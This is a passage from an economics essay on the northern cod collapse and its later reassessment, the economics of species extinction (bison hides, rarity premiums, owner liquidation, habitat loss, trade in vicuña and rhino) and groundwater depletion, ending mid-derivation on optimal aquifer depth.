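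The price did not soar after the collapse either. In 2011, when the main fishery had been closed for 19 years, Newfoundland fishermen received 60 Canadian cents a pound, according to *Cod Prices 2011* (2011), a price list from their union, the FFAW. By 2025 the best grade sold for $1.10 to $1.18, according to the FFAW's *Cod Prices 2025* (2025). Shoppers could buy cod from elsewhere, or another white fish. This substitution protected consumers, much as Julian Simon would have predicted, but it did not help the stock or the towns that depended on it.

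A higher price might not have helped, because it would have given companies and fishermen more reason to press the minister for a larger catch limit.

### From the advice of 1989 to the moratorium

In January 1989 government scientists advised that the total allowable catch would have to fall from 266,000 tonnes to 125,000 to meet the department's own target. The government set it at 235,000. The department had a rule that let it phase in painful cuts by moving only halfway towards the target, but that would still have meant a limit of about 195,000 tonnes.

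Ministers said openly that they wanted to limit job losses and believed they could keep the stock near its present size. John Crosbie, a Newfoundland politician who helped announce the limit and later became fisheries minister, wrote in his memoirs that a cut to 125,000 tonnes would have wiped out the offshore fishery and bankrupted its two main companies.

In March 1990 the Harris panel urged an immediate cut in fishing mortality to a rate of 0.30, or about a quarter of the fish each year, and then to 0.20. The minister accepted the panel's principles but refused to lower that year's catch limit again because of the hardship it would cause. In 1991 the limit was 190,000 tonnes, but the fleets landed only about 150,000.

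By June 1992, scientists estimated the spawning stock at between 72,000 and 110,000 tonnes, down from 1.6 million tonnes thirty years earlier. On 2 July, Crosbie closed the fishery for two years, which he said would be long enough for the stock to recover. The fishery stayed closed to most commercial fishing for 32 years. Harris later said that cutting the catch to about 120,000 tonnes in 1988 or 1989 would probably have prevented the disaster.

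The government at first expected the closure to put 9,000 fishermen and 10,000 plant workers out of work. That estimate was too low; Sustainable Fisheries UW puts the number at about 30,000. Brubaker's figure of 40,000 includes later closures of other Atlantic fisheries. Emergency payments started at $225 a week, and angry fishermen tried to force their way into the minister's press conference.

Crab and shrimp later replaced cod in Newfoundland's fishing industry, and in 2013 Schrank and Roy reported that the fishery was worth much more than before the moratorium. But the shellfish industry requires far less labour, so many of the people who lost work in 1992 gained nothing from the new catch.

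### Overfishing, cold water and missing capelin

Crosbie attributed the collapse mainly to "ecological factors". This explanation was convenient for the department that had set the catch limits, but it could still be correct.

In 1994, Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers made the best-known case that overfishing caused the collapse. Defenders of the department had blamed unusually cold water, but Hutchings and Myers replied that the water had sometimes been colder in the nineteenth century, when the stock did not collapse. They also argued that years of heavy fishing had removed the older fish, leaving few age groups able to breed.

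Another possibility was that the cod had produced too few young. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman (1997), in *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, tested this on six Canadian cod stocks, including some outside the northern cod's range. They found no drop in the number of young fish that should have supplied the spawning stock at the time of the collapse, and calculated that their method would almost certainly have detected an overall drop of 20%. Young fish also died faster when adults did, which fits the idea that crews were throwing back small cod dead. The study is good evidence against a failure of breeding, but weaker evidence against cold or hunger, which can also kill fish after they hatch.

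Other species had declined at the same time, including some that boats hardly fished. Schrank and Roy think overfishing is very unlikely to explain those declines. Capelin, a small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991. In Fisheries and Oceans Canada's current estimates, published in *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), natural mortality, the death rate from everything except fishing, jumped from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992 to 1994. About a third of the fish die in a year at a rate of 0.4, and more than nine in ten die at a rate of 2.5. The stock reached its lowest point in 1995, three years into the moratorium.

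That figure calls for caution because nobody observed those cod dying of natural causes. The model divides all deaths between fishing and everything else, so if crews hid part of their catch, it may count some of the fish they killed as natural deaths. George Rose and Carl Walters argued in 2019 that this had happened. According to The Narwhal, a Canadian magazine, they concluded that the department had underestimated overfishing and overestimated natural causes, both in the collapse and in the years since.

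Fisheries and Oceans Canada concedes in its *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024) that its model cannot rule out hidden catches as part of the estimated natural mortality. The department also found that the scarcity of capelin explains some of the jump in that mortality, though far from all of it.

Hidden catches are a plausible explanation for the high death rate. In 1991 European countries officially reported catching about 24,500 tonnes of cod just outside the Canadian zone, while Canada estimated their catch at 41,900 from surveillance. But this explanation fits 1991 better than 1993 and 1994. By then Canada had closed its fishery and the European Community had agreed to stop fishing northern cod outside the zone in 1993, so only a great deal of secret fishing could have produced that death rate.

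In 2002, Kenneth Drinkwater, a scientist at the department, offered a way to reconcile the two sides. He agreed that the water had been colder before, but said the cold lasted longer this time. A stock with many age groups might have survived several poor years, as it seems to have done in the nineteenth century, but overfishing had removed that protection. Drinkwater still considered overfishing the primary cause. Two other department scientists, Halliday and Pinhorn, rejected that conclusion in 2009 and blamed a large change in the ecosystem. In 2013, Schrank and Roy found no consensus on the cause.

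Drinkwater's account fits the evidence best because it explains why cod survived earlier cold periods and why they kept dying after most fishing had stopped. Hutchings himself later complained that people treat overfishing and the environment as alternative or merely additive causes, when a population's size and age structure affect how it responds to both. If that is right, the overly high catch limits did their worst damage by leaving the cod unable to withstand a bad decade that nobody had forecast.

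### Did politics destroy the stock?

In a chapter of a Hoover Institution book, Brubaker blames the government for the collapse far more than the fishing industry or the weather. She argues that politicians paid people to overfish and ignored scientists who told them to stop, and that they would have done neither if the fishermen had owned the fish.

Between 1981 and 1990, federal and provincial governments spent a net $2.9 billion on Newfoundland's fishery, far more than the catch was worth. More than half went to unemployment insurance. For many years a plant worker could qualify for 42 weeks of benefits with ten weeks of work, and by 1990 Newfoundland's fishermen received $1.60 in benefits for each dollar they earned from fishing. Provincial boards also lent money cheaply for bigger boats. The number of licensed fishermen in Atlantic Canada rose by 45% between 1974 and 1981.

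Economic theory supports Brubaker on this point. In the Gordon-Schaefer model, the fish stock under open access is proportional to the cost of running a boat, so a subsidy that halves the owner's cost also halves the stock. Northern cod had a catch limit, which should have prevented this. But because of the subsidies, thousands of voters and several large companies needed fish, and they pressed ministers to keep the limit high.

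Brubaker also says the department discouraged unwelcome science. An internal review in 1992 accused it of corrupting scientific information about the moratorium for political ends. In 1995, the department reprimanded Myers in writing after he told a newspaper that overfishing alone had caused the decline. Scientists who doubted the stock estimates had good reason to keep quiet, and ministers received a single consensus figure rather than a range of opinion.

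The 1989 decision is the best evidence for this argument. By then the scientists had corrected most of their error and calculated how large a cut in the catch was needed. The government had the legal power to make that cut but chose not to, and its ministers recorded their reasons.

Brubaker's political explanation is weaker for the years before 1989. Boats took 810,000 tonnes in 1968, when Canada had little control over the fishery, and the catch then fell by more than four-fifths in ten years. Canadian subsidies and elections cannot explain that fall. The explanation also depends on ministers having known that the catch limits were too high, but until the warnings of 1986 most of the official science indicated that they were not.

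A private owner could have made the same scientific mistake. The offshore companies supplied much of the misleading data, and they and their lenders invested as if the optimistic forecasts were true. Brubaker plausibly replies that owners would have listened to local fishermen and would have lost their own money if they were wrong. But a company close to bankruptcy may prefer a catch this year to a larger one in five years, and by Crosbie's account both large offshore companies would have failed if the catch limit had dropped to 125,000 tonnes. An owner who had borrowed less, or whose lenders accepted the future catch as security, would have had more reason to wait.

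Canadian ownership could not have covered the whole stock either. By Canadian estimates, foreign boats took nearly 49,000 tonnes from outside the zone in 1991, when the total catch was between 150,000 and 171,000 tonnes. Jake Rice, formerly the department's chief scientist, told Sustainable Fisheries UW that patrols later ruled out foreign overfishing as the primary cause of the collapse. Foreign fishing would still have reduced what a Canadian owner gained by catching less.

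Brubaker is therefore persuasive about why Canada failed to act once it knew of the danger, but less so about why it took so long to find out. Cod left in the sea had no market price, so treating the case as a contest between politics and markets is also misleading. The catch limit had to restrain fishing as a price restrains the use of copper. It failed because for years it was based on a false estimate of the stock, and when the estimate became more accurate, ministers refused to lower the limit to match.

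### Reopening the fishery and relabelling the stock

Recovery took much longer than two years. Fisheries and Oceans Canada considers a stock seriously harmed when its spawning stock biomass is below a level called the limit reference point. In 2005 northern cod stood at about 1% of that level. The stock grew between 2010 and 2016, then levelled off. In 2024 the government lifted the moratorium and allowed a commercial catch of about 18,000 tonnes. It doubled the catch limit in 2025 and raised it again to 59,000 tonnes for the 2026–27 season, according to the department's *2026-27 2J3KL Northern cod fishery management approach*.

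In 2026 the department estimated the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes and classed it as healthy, with a probability of 70%. Canada classes a fish stock as critical below the limit reference point, healthy above a higher threshold called the upper stock reference, and cautious between the two. Northern cod moved from critical to healthy in three years, mainly because these thresholds were lowered.

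From 2010 the limit was the average spawning stock of the 1980s, the last decade when the cod had produced a reasonable number of young. In 2023 scientists extended their model back to 1954 and replaced that limit with 40% of the stock that would give the maximum sustainable yield. The table shows the effect in thousands of tonnes. Its limits are approximate, calculated by dividing each published stock estimate by its published ratio to the limit. The figures for 2024 and 2025 are from Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024) and *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025).

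| Year of estimate | Spawning stock | Limit reference point | Stock divided by limit | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, old method | 411 | 790 | 0.52 | Critical |
| 2021, new method | 368 | 320 | 1.16 | Cautious |
| 2024 | 342 | 280 | 1.24 | Cautious |
| 2025 | 524 | 260 | 2.02 | Healthy from September 2025 |
| 2026 | 542 | 240 | 2.28 | Healthy |

For 2021, the new method gave a slightly lower estimate of cod than the old one, but still moved the stock out of the critical zone. Fisheries and Oceans Canada said the change came from lowering the limit. The 2026 stock of 542,000 tonnes is about two-thirds of the old limit, so northern cod would still be in the critical zone by that standard. Oceans North, a conservation group, calculated in *New DFO definitions don’t mean Northern cod population is healthy* (2025) that the new threshold for a healthy stock was 270,000 tonnes below the old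 threshold for a critical one.

The limit has also kept falling since 2023. When more cod die of natural causes, the model lowers its estimate of the stock size that would produce the maximum sustainable yield, and this lowers the limit. Worse conditions for cod can therefore improve their official status. The department's scientists warned of this in 2024. In 2026 they added that their view of the stock had tended to improve with each assessment by more than the change in biomass justified.

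Paul Regular, who leads the assessments, had argued in *Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model* (2025) for keeping a limit tied to the production of young fish. That limit varied by 48,000 tonnes across three versions of the model, while the kind of limit the department adopted varied by about 260,000 tonnes.

There is still a reasonable case for a lower limit. Rice argues that climate and ocean conditions have reduced the number of cod these waters can support, so the stock would not reach the old target even without fishing. Fishing has killed less than 5% of the older cod each year since 2004, yet the stock stopped growing for most of a decade. Regular found no sign that breeding had faltered when the stock was at its lowest on record, and he has said that the stock is now above the level at which its productivity is seriously impaired.

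The advocacy group Oceana Canada objects to the "healthy" label and to what may follow from it. Its *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026) attributes the label largely to the new reference points and denies that the amount of cod has meaningfully increased. The new reference points do largely explain the stock's move out of the critical zone. But the denial of growth goes too far if the government's latest figures are sound, because they show the spawning stock growing from 338,000 tonnes in 2024 to 542,000 in 2026.

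But the department has revised those figures substantially. It first put the 2024 figure at 342,000 tonnes, then raised it to 444,000 a year later and lowered it to 338,000 the year after that. In 2026 the scientists stabilized the model by leaving out tagging data collected since 2020, which conflicted with the surveys and reported catches. They do not yet know why fishermen are returning so few tags. The growth is probably real, since capelin have also increased and the water has been warmer, but its size is much less certain.

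The present catch is small compared with those of the 1980s, and the department now has independent surveys that it trusts more than trawlers' catch rates. Of the annual catches its scientists tested, the closest to the new catch limit was about 64,000 tonnes. At that level, they estimated a 44% chance that the stock would be smaller in 2029 and a 5% chance that it would return to the critical zone. The 5% figure depends on the new boundary for that zone, so it is reassuring only if one accepts the new definition of serious harm.

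Neighbouring cod stocks have done worse. The stock off Newfoundland's south coast remains in the critical zone, and researchers have found signs that it breeds less successfully when fish are scarce, which they have not found in northern cod. The stock in the northern Gulf of St. Lawrence has been critical since 1990. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Stock Status Update of Atlantic Cod (Gadus morhua)* (2026) puts it at 30% of its limit in 2025, three years after the government closed the commercial cod fishery there. In the last full assessment, scientists estimated that its spawning stock had less than a 4% chance of growing over four years, even with no catch.

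## Extinction: when the market price does not protect the last animals

People have hunted some species to extinction and come close with many others. By contrast, the northern cod stock contained enough fish to recover even at its lowest. The Gordon-Schaefer model predicts this because the last fish cost more to catch than they sell for, and the same reasoning implies that hunted animals should be safe from extinction.

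The protection fails if the last animals are still cheap to kill, or if a buyer will pay more than it costs to find them. It can fail even when one person owns the whole population. It also does nothing for animals that die because people want the land they live on.

### The plains bison and the steady price of leather

North America had 25 to 30 million bison in the sixteenth century. Settlers took more than a hundred years to clear them from the country east of the Mississippi. Hunters then killed most of the 10 to 15 million left on the Great Plains in little more than ten years, and by the late 1880s fewer than 100 wild animals remained there. Taylor (2011), in *Buffalo Hunt*, attributes this sudden slaughter to a new way of tanning hides, open access to the herds, and a hide price that hardly changed with the number of hides on sale.

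Before 1870, hunters killed bison mainly for meat, which spoiled on the way to distant markets, or for the thick winter coat, used as a carriage rug. A hide taken in summer was almost worthless because nobody had a cheap way to turn it into leather. Tanners in England and Germany found one in about 1870. *The Times* of London reported in 1872 that New York tanners had tried and failed, but that English buyers had taken several bales and ordered 10,000 more hides. Manufacturers wanted the tough leather for boot soles and for the belts that drove factory machines.

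A hunter could now get nearly $3 for a hide. Taylor estimates that a crew of four killing 60 bison a day could take in $4,500 a month, while four cattle hands together earned about $200. Hunters came to the plains in large numbers and left most of the meat to rot. Nobody owned the herds, and no effective law limited the hunting.

Tanners could use cattle hides for the same purposes as bison hides, and the world trade in cattle hides was huge. Even in the peak year of 1875, bison made up only 3% to 4% of the world's hide exports. In a small market, so many bison hides would have pushed the price down and led some hunters to quit. Taylor estimates that an exported bison hide sold for $4.12 in 1873, $2.96 in 1878 and $3.46 in 1884, when the herds were gone.

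These are prices for hides in general, because few records of bison prices survive. To show that bison prices moved with other hide prices, Taylor relies on 36 months of leather prices from 1878 to 1880, in which the price of bison sole leather closely followed that of cattle leather. That is fair evidence that buyers treated the two as substitutes, though it covers only the end of the southern hunt.

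In Julian Simon's account of copper, substitutes relieve scarcity. For bison hides, a substitute was available from the start, and it kept boot buyers from noticing that the animals were disappearing. A rising price would have attracted more hunters, but Taylor suggests that it might also have led governments and ranchers to act sooner.

Nobody counted how many bison were killed. When Colonel Richard Dodge asked three railways for their figures in the 1870s, only one supplied them, reporting about 460,000 hides over three years. Taylor used American export statistics, which do not separate bison hides from cattle hides. He divided the value of each year's exports by the price of a hide, then subtracted an estimate of the cattle hides. For that estimate, he assumed that all exported hides came from cattle in 1870 and again in 1886, and that the share of cattle hides that was exported changed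 steadily in between. This left about six million bison hides, or nearly nine million animals killed after allowing for waste.

This method would count any temporary surge in cattle-hide exports as bison hides. As a check, Taylor compared Britain and France, whose tanners could use bison hides, with Canada, where he found no sign that tanners could. During the southern hunt of the 1870s, the American share of raw hides imported by Britain and France rose by nearly 5 percentage points from close to zero, while Canada saw no similar surge. The rise during the smaller northern hunt of the early 1880s was too small to distinguish from chance, so the southern estimate is much more reliable.

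Other explanations blame the army and the railways. Several generals welcomed the loss of the herds because it would weaken the Native nations who depended on them, and President Grant's interior secretary wrote that he "would not seriously regret" it. In 1874 Grant let a bill to restrict the hunt die unsigned. Taylor replies that soldiers are recorded as killing tens or hundreds of bison, not millions, and that the Union Pacific Railroad had crossed bison country several years before the slaughter began.

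Grant's inaction is still part of the explanation, because the herds stayed open to everyone only as long as the government allowed it. The same government limited the killing of fur seals on Alaska's Pribilof Islands to 100,000 a year. Patrolling the plains would have been much harder, but Taylor points out that officials could have taxed bison hides at the ports.

Taylor calls his three conditions jointly necessary and sufficient. They explain the speed of the American slaughter well, but bison could also disappear without them. Canada's smaller herds were gone by 1879, before American hide hunters moved north. Métis and other Indigenous people had hunted those herds for decades, eating the meat and selling robes and dried meat to traders.

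In *Buffaloed*, a 2011 post on the blog Cafe Hayek, the economist Donald Boudreaux drew a more cheerful lesson from Taylor's research, describing the episode as one in which capitalist institutions worked. A few ranchers caught wild bison in the 1870s and 1880s and bred them. Taylor writes that these private herds "probably saved the buffalo from extinction", and Boudreaux thinks "probably" is unnecessary. He thinks the flat price of hides shows only that cattle leather was a good substitute.

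Boudreaux is right that the ranchers mattered, since almost all bison alive today descend from five of their herds. But the price of hides can't have prompted them to act, because it had not risen. Robes and trophies did become more expensive, which fits Harold Demsetz's theory of property rights. Even so, the ranchers saved the species but acted too late to save the herds that people had depended on for food. Those people bore much of the loss, and hide buyers did not pay for it.

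### Buyers who pay for rarity

A bison hide sold for about the same price whether millions of animals were left or almost none. But some buyers want an animal because it is rare. *Rarity Value and Species Extinction* (Courchamp, Angulo and colleagues, 2006) analyzes this case by changing one assumption in the Gordon-Schaefer model, so that the price rises as the population falls.

The table illustrates their argument with invented figures.

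| Animals left | Cost of catching one | Price if buyers ignore rarity | Price if buyers value rarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $50 | $100 | $100 |
| 1,000 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 500 | $200 | $100 | $150 |
| 200 | $500 | $100 | $500 |
| 100 | $1,000 | $100 | $2,000 |
| 50 | $2,000 | $100 | $8,000 |

If buyers ignore rarity, hunting pays only while more than 1,000 animals are left. If a disease cuts the population to 100, hunters stop and the animals can recover.

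If buyers value rarity, hunters still stop hunting at 500 animals, where they would spend $200 to earn $150. At 200 animals they break even, and below that number each kill makes the next one more profitable. A population slightly above 200 tends to recover, while one slightly below it heads for extinction, so 200 is an unstable equilibrium. The species could seem safe at 1,000 for decades until a hard winter or a burst of poaching took it below 200.

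An Allee effect occurs when animals breed or survive less well because there are few of them, for instance because they cannot find mates. Courchamp and colleagues call their version the anthropogenic Allee effect because people create it. It requires prices to rise with rarity, and to rise fast enough to exceed the cost of finding the last animals.

There is some evidence that rarer animals fetch higher prices. Courchamp and colleagues adjusted for wing size and found that villagers in Papua New Guinea charged collectors more for rarer butterflies. For a given trophy size, hunters paid more to shoot the rarer of 57 kinds of wild sheep, goats and their relatives. The rank correlations were moderate, at 0.39 for butterflies and 0.34 for trophies, where 1 would mean that a rarer animal always had a higher price. A large French dealer in reptiles and amphibians also charged more, weight for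 weight, for species listed under CITES, the treaty that restricts international trade in threatened wildlife.

Courchamp and colleagues then looked at 133 species that CITES had moved to its strictest list. Officials had recorded illegal trade in 89 of them, and for 23 of those the trade peaked within a year of the move. The researchers suggest the new status advertised the species' rarity. But governments propose these changes 9 to 15 months before they take effect, so traders also have a reason to stock up before the rules tighten.

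Courchamp and colleagues warn that correlation does not prove causation. They write that the only true test would be to follow how demand for one species changes as it becomes rarer, which they consider infeasible. Comparing different species is a poor substitute because rare animals cost more to find and governments issue few permits to shoot protected ones. Their prices could therefore be high even if nobody valued rarity itself.

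White abalone, a shellfish considered a delicacy in California, comes closer to the single-species test. Between 1972 and 1992 its price rose sharply while the catch per ship collapsed, and the population eventually fell by more than 99.99%. But ordinary scarcity would produce the same pattern. The great auk may be a case that ended in extinction. People had already made the bird rare by killing it for food and feathers, and museums and collectors then competed for the last skins and eggs.

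*Rare Species Are Valued Big Time* (Angulo and Courchamp, 2009) reports an online experiment that tested people's preference for rarity separately from cost. Visitors to a website could choose a slideshow of rare animals or one of common animals, with no other information about either. Neither slideshow ever loaded, and the researchers recorded which one visitors chose and how long they waited. Of the 1,240 visitors who tried only once, 60% chose the rare animals. Among those who tried both, first choices were almost evenly split. The experiment shows a mild preference for rarity among people who paid nothing, whereas the extinction model requires at least a few buyers who will pay almost any price.

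Demand can also threaten the last animals of a species when buyers do not care which species they get. Taylor and Weder (2023) give the example of sharks caught for shark fin soup in *On the Economics of Extinction and Mass Extinctions*. As one species runs out, fishers turn to those that remain. The total catch can stay high while one species after another collapses, much as trawlers' catch rates stayed high while northern cod declined.

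### An owner who would rather have the money

Ownership ends the race between hunters, but an owner may still kill every animal. Struben quotes Colin Clark's 1973 condition for this in *Decision rules and assumptions in overexploitation of renewable resources*. An owner who wants the greatest present value will exterminate a population if the discount rate is more than twice the population's maximum reproductive potential. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which the owner marks down later income, often because money could earn that much elsewhere. The maximum reproductive potential is the population's fastest possible yearly growth rate.

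The second condition for Clark's result is that every animal, down to the last one, must sell for more than it costs to catch. *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction* (Sinn, 1982) restates this condition.

Suppose an owner has 1,000 animals that increase by 5% a year. Each sells for $1,000 and costs $100 to catch, however few are left. Killing them all brings in $900,000 now. Killing only the yearly increase of 50 brings in $45,000 a year forever. If the owner's discount rate is 3%, that income is worth $1.5 million today, so the owner keeps the herd. At 12% it is worth only $375,000, and the owner makes more by killing the whole herd and investing the money.

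The break-even rate in this example is 5%, half of what Clark's rule gives, because his rule also covers animals that become more expensive to catch as they become rarer. Leaving one of those animals alive lets it breed and also makes the others cheaper to catch. If even the last animal can be caught at a profit, then under the usual assumptions about costs, the saving on catching the others adds at most another 5% a year. The herd can therefore never return more than 10% a year, and an owner with a higher discount rate will always catch every animal. At discount rates between 5% and 10%, the choice depends on the costs of catching them.

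In Struben's reconstruction of Clark's main example, the blue whale, the maximum reproductive potential is about 10%. Extinction would then be guaranteed only if the discount rate were above 20% and hunters could still profit from finding the last whale in an ocean.

Sinn showed how much depends on that cost in a reply to the economist Vernon Smith, who had argued in 1977 that harvesting a slow-growing species to extinction could be best. In Smith's equations, a small enough crew could catch animals profitably however rare they became. Sinn went back to H. Scott Gordon's assumption that a crew's catch depends on how many fish there are, not on how many other crews are working. The cost of catching the last fish then rises without limit, so the owner always leaves some. Sinn accepted that Clark's result could still hold for animals that gather in herds or shoals, which may be easy to catch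 even when few are left.

The number of animals at the start also matters. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser found in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource* that when benefits are not proportional to the harvest, a discount rate above the species' growth potential makes extinction optimal only if the starting stock is small. One reason is that selling a large herd all at once could drive down the price. An owner with many animals may therefore keep them even at a discount rate that would lead the owner of a small herd to harvest them all.

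Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, added a less reassuring result for species with a minimum viable population, below which they dwindle even without hunting. A stock just above that minimum grows so slowly that killing the animals now can be more profitable than waiting for a later harvest, even at a low discount rate. The last few may be too expensive to catch, but the species will still die out if hunting remains profitable until the population falls below the minimum.

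Cropper points out that open-access hunting may have reduced the stock to that level. If a government waits until a species is nearly gone before giving somebody ownership, the owner may therefore gain by killing the last animals, even though the same person might have looked after a healthy population.

An owner who expects rarity to raise the price has more reason to delay killing the animals. A premium for rarity could therefore help conservation where ownership is secure, but it speeds up hunting under open access.

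In these models, an "optimal" plan is only the one that yields the greatest value included in the model. Fisher (1987), in *Aspects of Species Extinction*, adds a value for the animals and plants that people leave alone. Wheat in the American Northwest, for example, loses its resistance to a disease called rust within about five years, and breeders need wild varieties to restore it. Including such benefits raises the number of animals and plants worth keeping and makes extinction less likely, though still possible. But much of this value is an externality that a private owner has no reason to count, because the owner cannot charge every future farmer for a useful gene.

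### Habitat loss and the species without a price

Many species go extinct even though nobody wants to buy them. Fisher reports that most informed people consider habitat loss a bigger cause of extinction than harvesting. People drain wetlands, clear forests for farms and houses, pollute what remains, and introduce foreign species that harm the native ones. A farmer deciding whether to clear a forest compares the value of the crops with the value of the timber, and neither includes the value of a rare frog that lives there.

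A species can die out even when the market for land works well. In *The economics of species extinction*, Fraser, Roberts and Brock review Timothy Swanson's 1994 argument that a species dies out when people see it as an "inferior asset". If cattle earn more than wild animals on the same land, a landowner will replace the animals with cattle. Clear property rights do not prevent this, and they may make the switch easier. The owner also has little reason to count the option value of a species that might prove useful later.

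Fraser and colleagues note that many researchers doubt that hunting alone often exterminates a species, because the last animals cost too much to find. More often, hunting finishes off a population that has already lost much of its habitat. Taylor and Weder's model helps explain how habitat loss and hunting combine. Small populations usually grow faster relative to their size, which helps them survive hunting, but habitat loss limits this growth. If demand also concentrates on the remaining species, several can die out in quick succession. Slower growth also makes Clark's condition for an owner to liquidate the population easier to meet.

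The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the main record of these losses, the Red List. Its October 2025 update classed 48,646 species as threatened with extinction, out of 172,620 assessed. It also lists roughly 900 species as extinct since 1500. The number of threatened species has risen partly because the IUCN keeps assessing more species; it had assessed about 150,300 when Taylor and Weder wrote in 2023. Most species have never been assessed.

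The count of extinctions is almost certainly too low, because the IUCN declares a species extinct only when there is no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died. Taylor and Weder cite Gerardo Ceballos and colleagues, who estimated in 2015 that vertebrates had been dying out since 1900 at 22 times the natural rate. Including species that survive only in captivity or are presumed extinct raised the figure to 53 times. Both multiples depend on a natural rate that researchers often estimate from an incomplete fossil record, but that estimate would have to be too low by a factor of 22 to account for even the smaller multiple.

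### Can ownership and trade save a species?

Some economists think that wild animals die out because the law stops people from owning and selling them. Edgar (2023) argues in *Saving Scarce Species from Extinction through Free Enterprise* that if governments lifted these bans, entrepreneurs might breed endangered species in large numbers for profit. Boudreaux observed that farmers keep billions of chickens alive because they profit from them.

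The best example supporting this view is the vicuña, a small relative of the llama that lives high in the Andes. It has very fine wool, and hunters nearly wiped it out. Fraser and colleagues, following the economist Partha Dasgupta, credit its recovery to a change in the law that let local communities shear the animals and sell the fibre. A live vicuña can be shorn again, so the communities gained a reason to keep poachers away.

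The change in rights probably does not explain all of the recovery. Andean governments had banned hunting and set up guarded reserves from the 1960s, and vicuña numbers were rising before most communities sold any fibre. The vicuña also suits this arrangement unusually well, because people can harvest its fibre without killing it and a village can watch over the animals nearby. Bison were harder to own because they were difficult to tame and needed vast fenced pastures.

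*Trade tragedy and the commons* (Copeland and Taylor, 2009) sorts resource-rich countries by how well they can enforce property rights as world prices change. The same price rise could pay for guards in one country and attract more poachers in another.

Trade bans have weaknesses too. Taylor and Weder found that population data showed the danger to many sharks long before CITES acted, and that the eventual restrictions were weak and left out many threatened species.

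The argument over trade is fiercest for rhinos. Their horn grows back after trimming, so in principle a rancher could sell it repeatedly, as Andean villagers sell vicuña fibre. But CITES has banned international commercial trade in horn since 1977, and most buyers are in Asia. The South African rancher John Hume bred about 2,000 southern white rhinos, hoping the ban would end, but guarding them cost more than he could afford. Nobody bid when he put the herd up for auction in 2023, and the conservation organisation African Parks later bought it to release the animals into the wild.

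Supporters of legal trade say that horn sales would have paid Hume's guards and undercut the poachers. Opponents reply that a legal market would attract new customers and let criminals pass off poached horn as farmed. A large supply of farmed horn could push the price below what it costs to poach a rhino if buyers accepted it as readily as tanners accepted cattle hides in place of bison hides. But if buyers prefer horn from wild animals because it is rare, farming may do little to protect rhinos that don't live on farms.

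## Groundwater: weak ownership and slow depletion

A farmer usually needs land to drill a well, so fewer people can take groundwater than can fish an open sea. But water can still flow out from under the land a farmer owns.

An aquifer is a layer of rock, sand or gravel that holds water in its pores. Rain and rivers refill it from above (recharge). A pump lowers the water around its well into a funnel shape, and water flows in from under the neighbouring land. Where many wells draw on the same aquifer, these funnels overlap and the water table, the top of the saturated layer, falls under everyone's land. If a farmer leaves water in the ground for next year, the neighbours can therefore pump much of it.

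The law often does little to stop this. In Texas, the rule of capture generally lets landowners pump as much as they like, even if a neighbour's well goes dry, unless a local district sets limits. California requires farmers to put the water to reasonable use, but Ayres, Meng and Plantinga write in *Do Environmental Markets Improve on Open Access?* (2019) that in practice this left them free to pump without limit. *How Transaction Costs Obstruct Collective Action* (2018) found that the rules left pumping unconstrained in 309 of California's 445 groundwater basins.

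In *The Economics of Groundwater Governance Institutions Across the Globe*, Edwards and Guilfoos (2020) attribute open access in many groundwater basins to the high cost of governing them. They also find that rules can emerge at fairly low cost where the water is most valuable, much as Harold Demsetz's theory of property rights predicts.

### The rising cost of pumping

Groundwater has a partial price signal, because deeper water takes more energy to lift. At 12 cents a kilowatt-hour, an ordinary farm pump uses about 0.06 cents of electricity to lift a cubic metre of water by one metre.

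Suppose 100 farms share an aquifer in which each metre of depth holds 10 million cubic metres of water. Each farm pumps 120,000 cubic metres a year from 50 metres down and pays $3,600 for the energy. Together they pump 12 million cubic metres, while recharge supplies 2 million, so the water table falls by a metre a year. That adds $72 to each farm's yearly bill, or 2%. A farmer can easily overlook this in a year when crop prices or the weather change much more.

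The farmer also has little to gain by pumping less. If one farm takes an extra 100,000 cubic metres, the water table falls by one centimetre. All the farms together then pay $72 a year more, but the farm that took the water pays only 72 cents of it, so 99% of the added cost is an externality.

The Mojave Desert, north-east of Los Angeles, is the driest desert in North America. Its water table fell by 30 feet (about 9 metres) between 1964 and 1990. At the energy price in the example, pumping water up that extra distance adds only about half a cent per cubic metre. Farmers went on growing alfalfa, pistachios and stone fruit.

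Subsidies can remove even this weak signal. The Indian state of Punjab has given farmers free electricity for most of the years since 1997, so they pay nothing extra for energy as the water gets deeper, though they eventually have to deepen their wells. Many parts of India ration electricity instead, which limits the hours a pump can run but doesn't reward farmers for using less water in those hours.

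The cost of lifting water is also a poor measure of how much remains. Lifting water from 50 metres costs the same whether the aquifer ends at 60 metres or 600.

### Gisser and Sánchez's challenge

In 1980 the economists Micha Gisser and David Sánchez questioned whether the waste was worth preventing. They compared unregulated pumping in the Pecos Basin of New Mexico with the most profitable plan a single manager could follow, and found almost no difference. Neha Khanna, an environmental economist, told Binghamton University that economists had always believed managing groundwater would bring little gain and had largely ignored the subject.

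The example of the 100 farms helps explain how Gisser and Sánchez could be right. The farms cannot pump six times the recharge forever. As the water table falls, pumping becomes more expensive and the farms use less, until they take only the 2 million cubic metres that recharge supplies. A manager eventually pumps the same amount, because the water table is stable only when pumping equals recharge, but stops the decline sooner, at a shallower depth.

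The difference in depth follows from the cost that each cubic metre imposes on later pumping. Call the yearly recharge R, the volume of water in a metre of the aquifer V, the discount rate r, and the cost of lifting a cubic metre by one metre c. Once pumping has settled at R, taking one more cubic metre lowers the water table by 1/V metres and raises the yearly bill by c × R/V. If that lasts forever, it is worth c × R/(r × V) today. The manager counts this cost and the unregulated farmers ignore it. It equals the cost of lifting a cubic metre a further R/(r × V) metres, so

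difference in final depth = R / (r × V)

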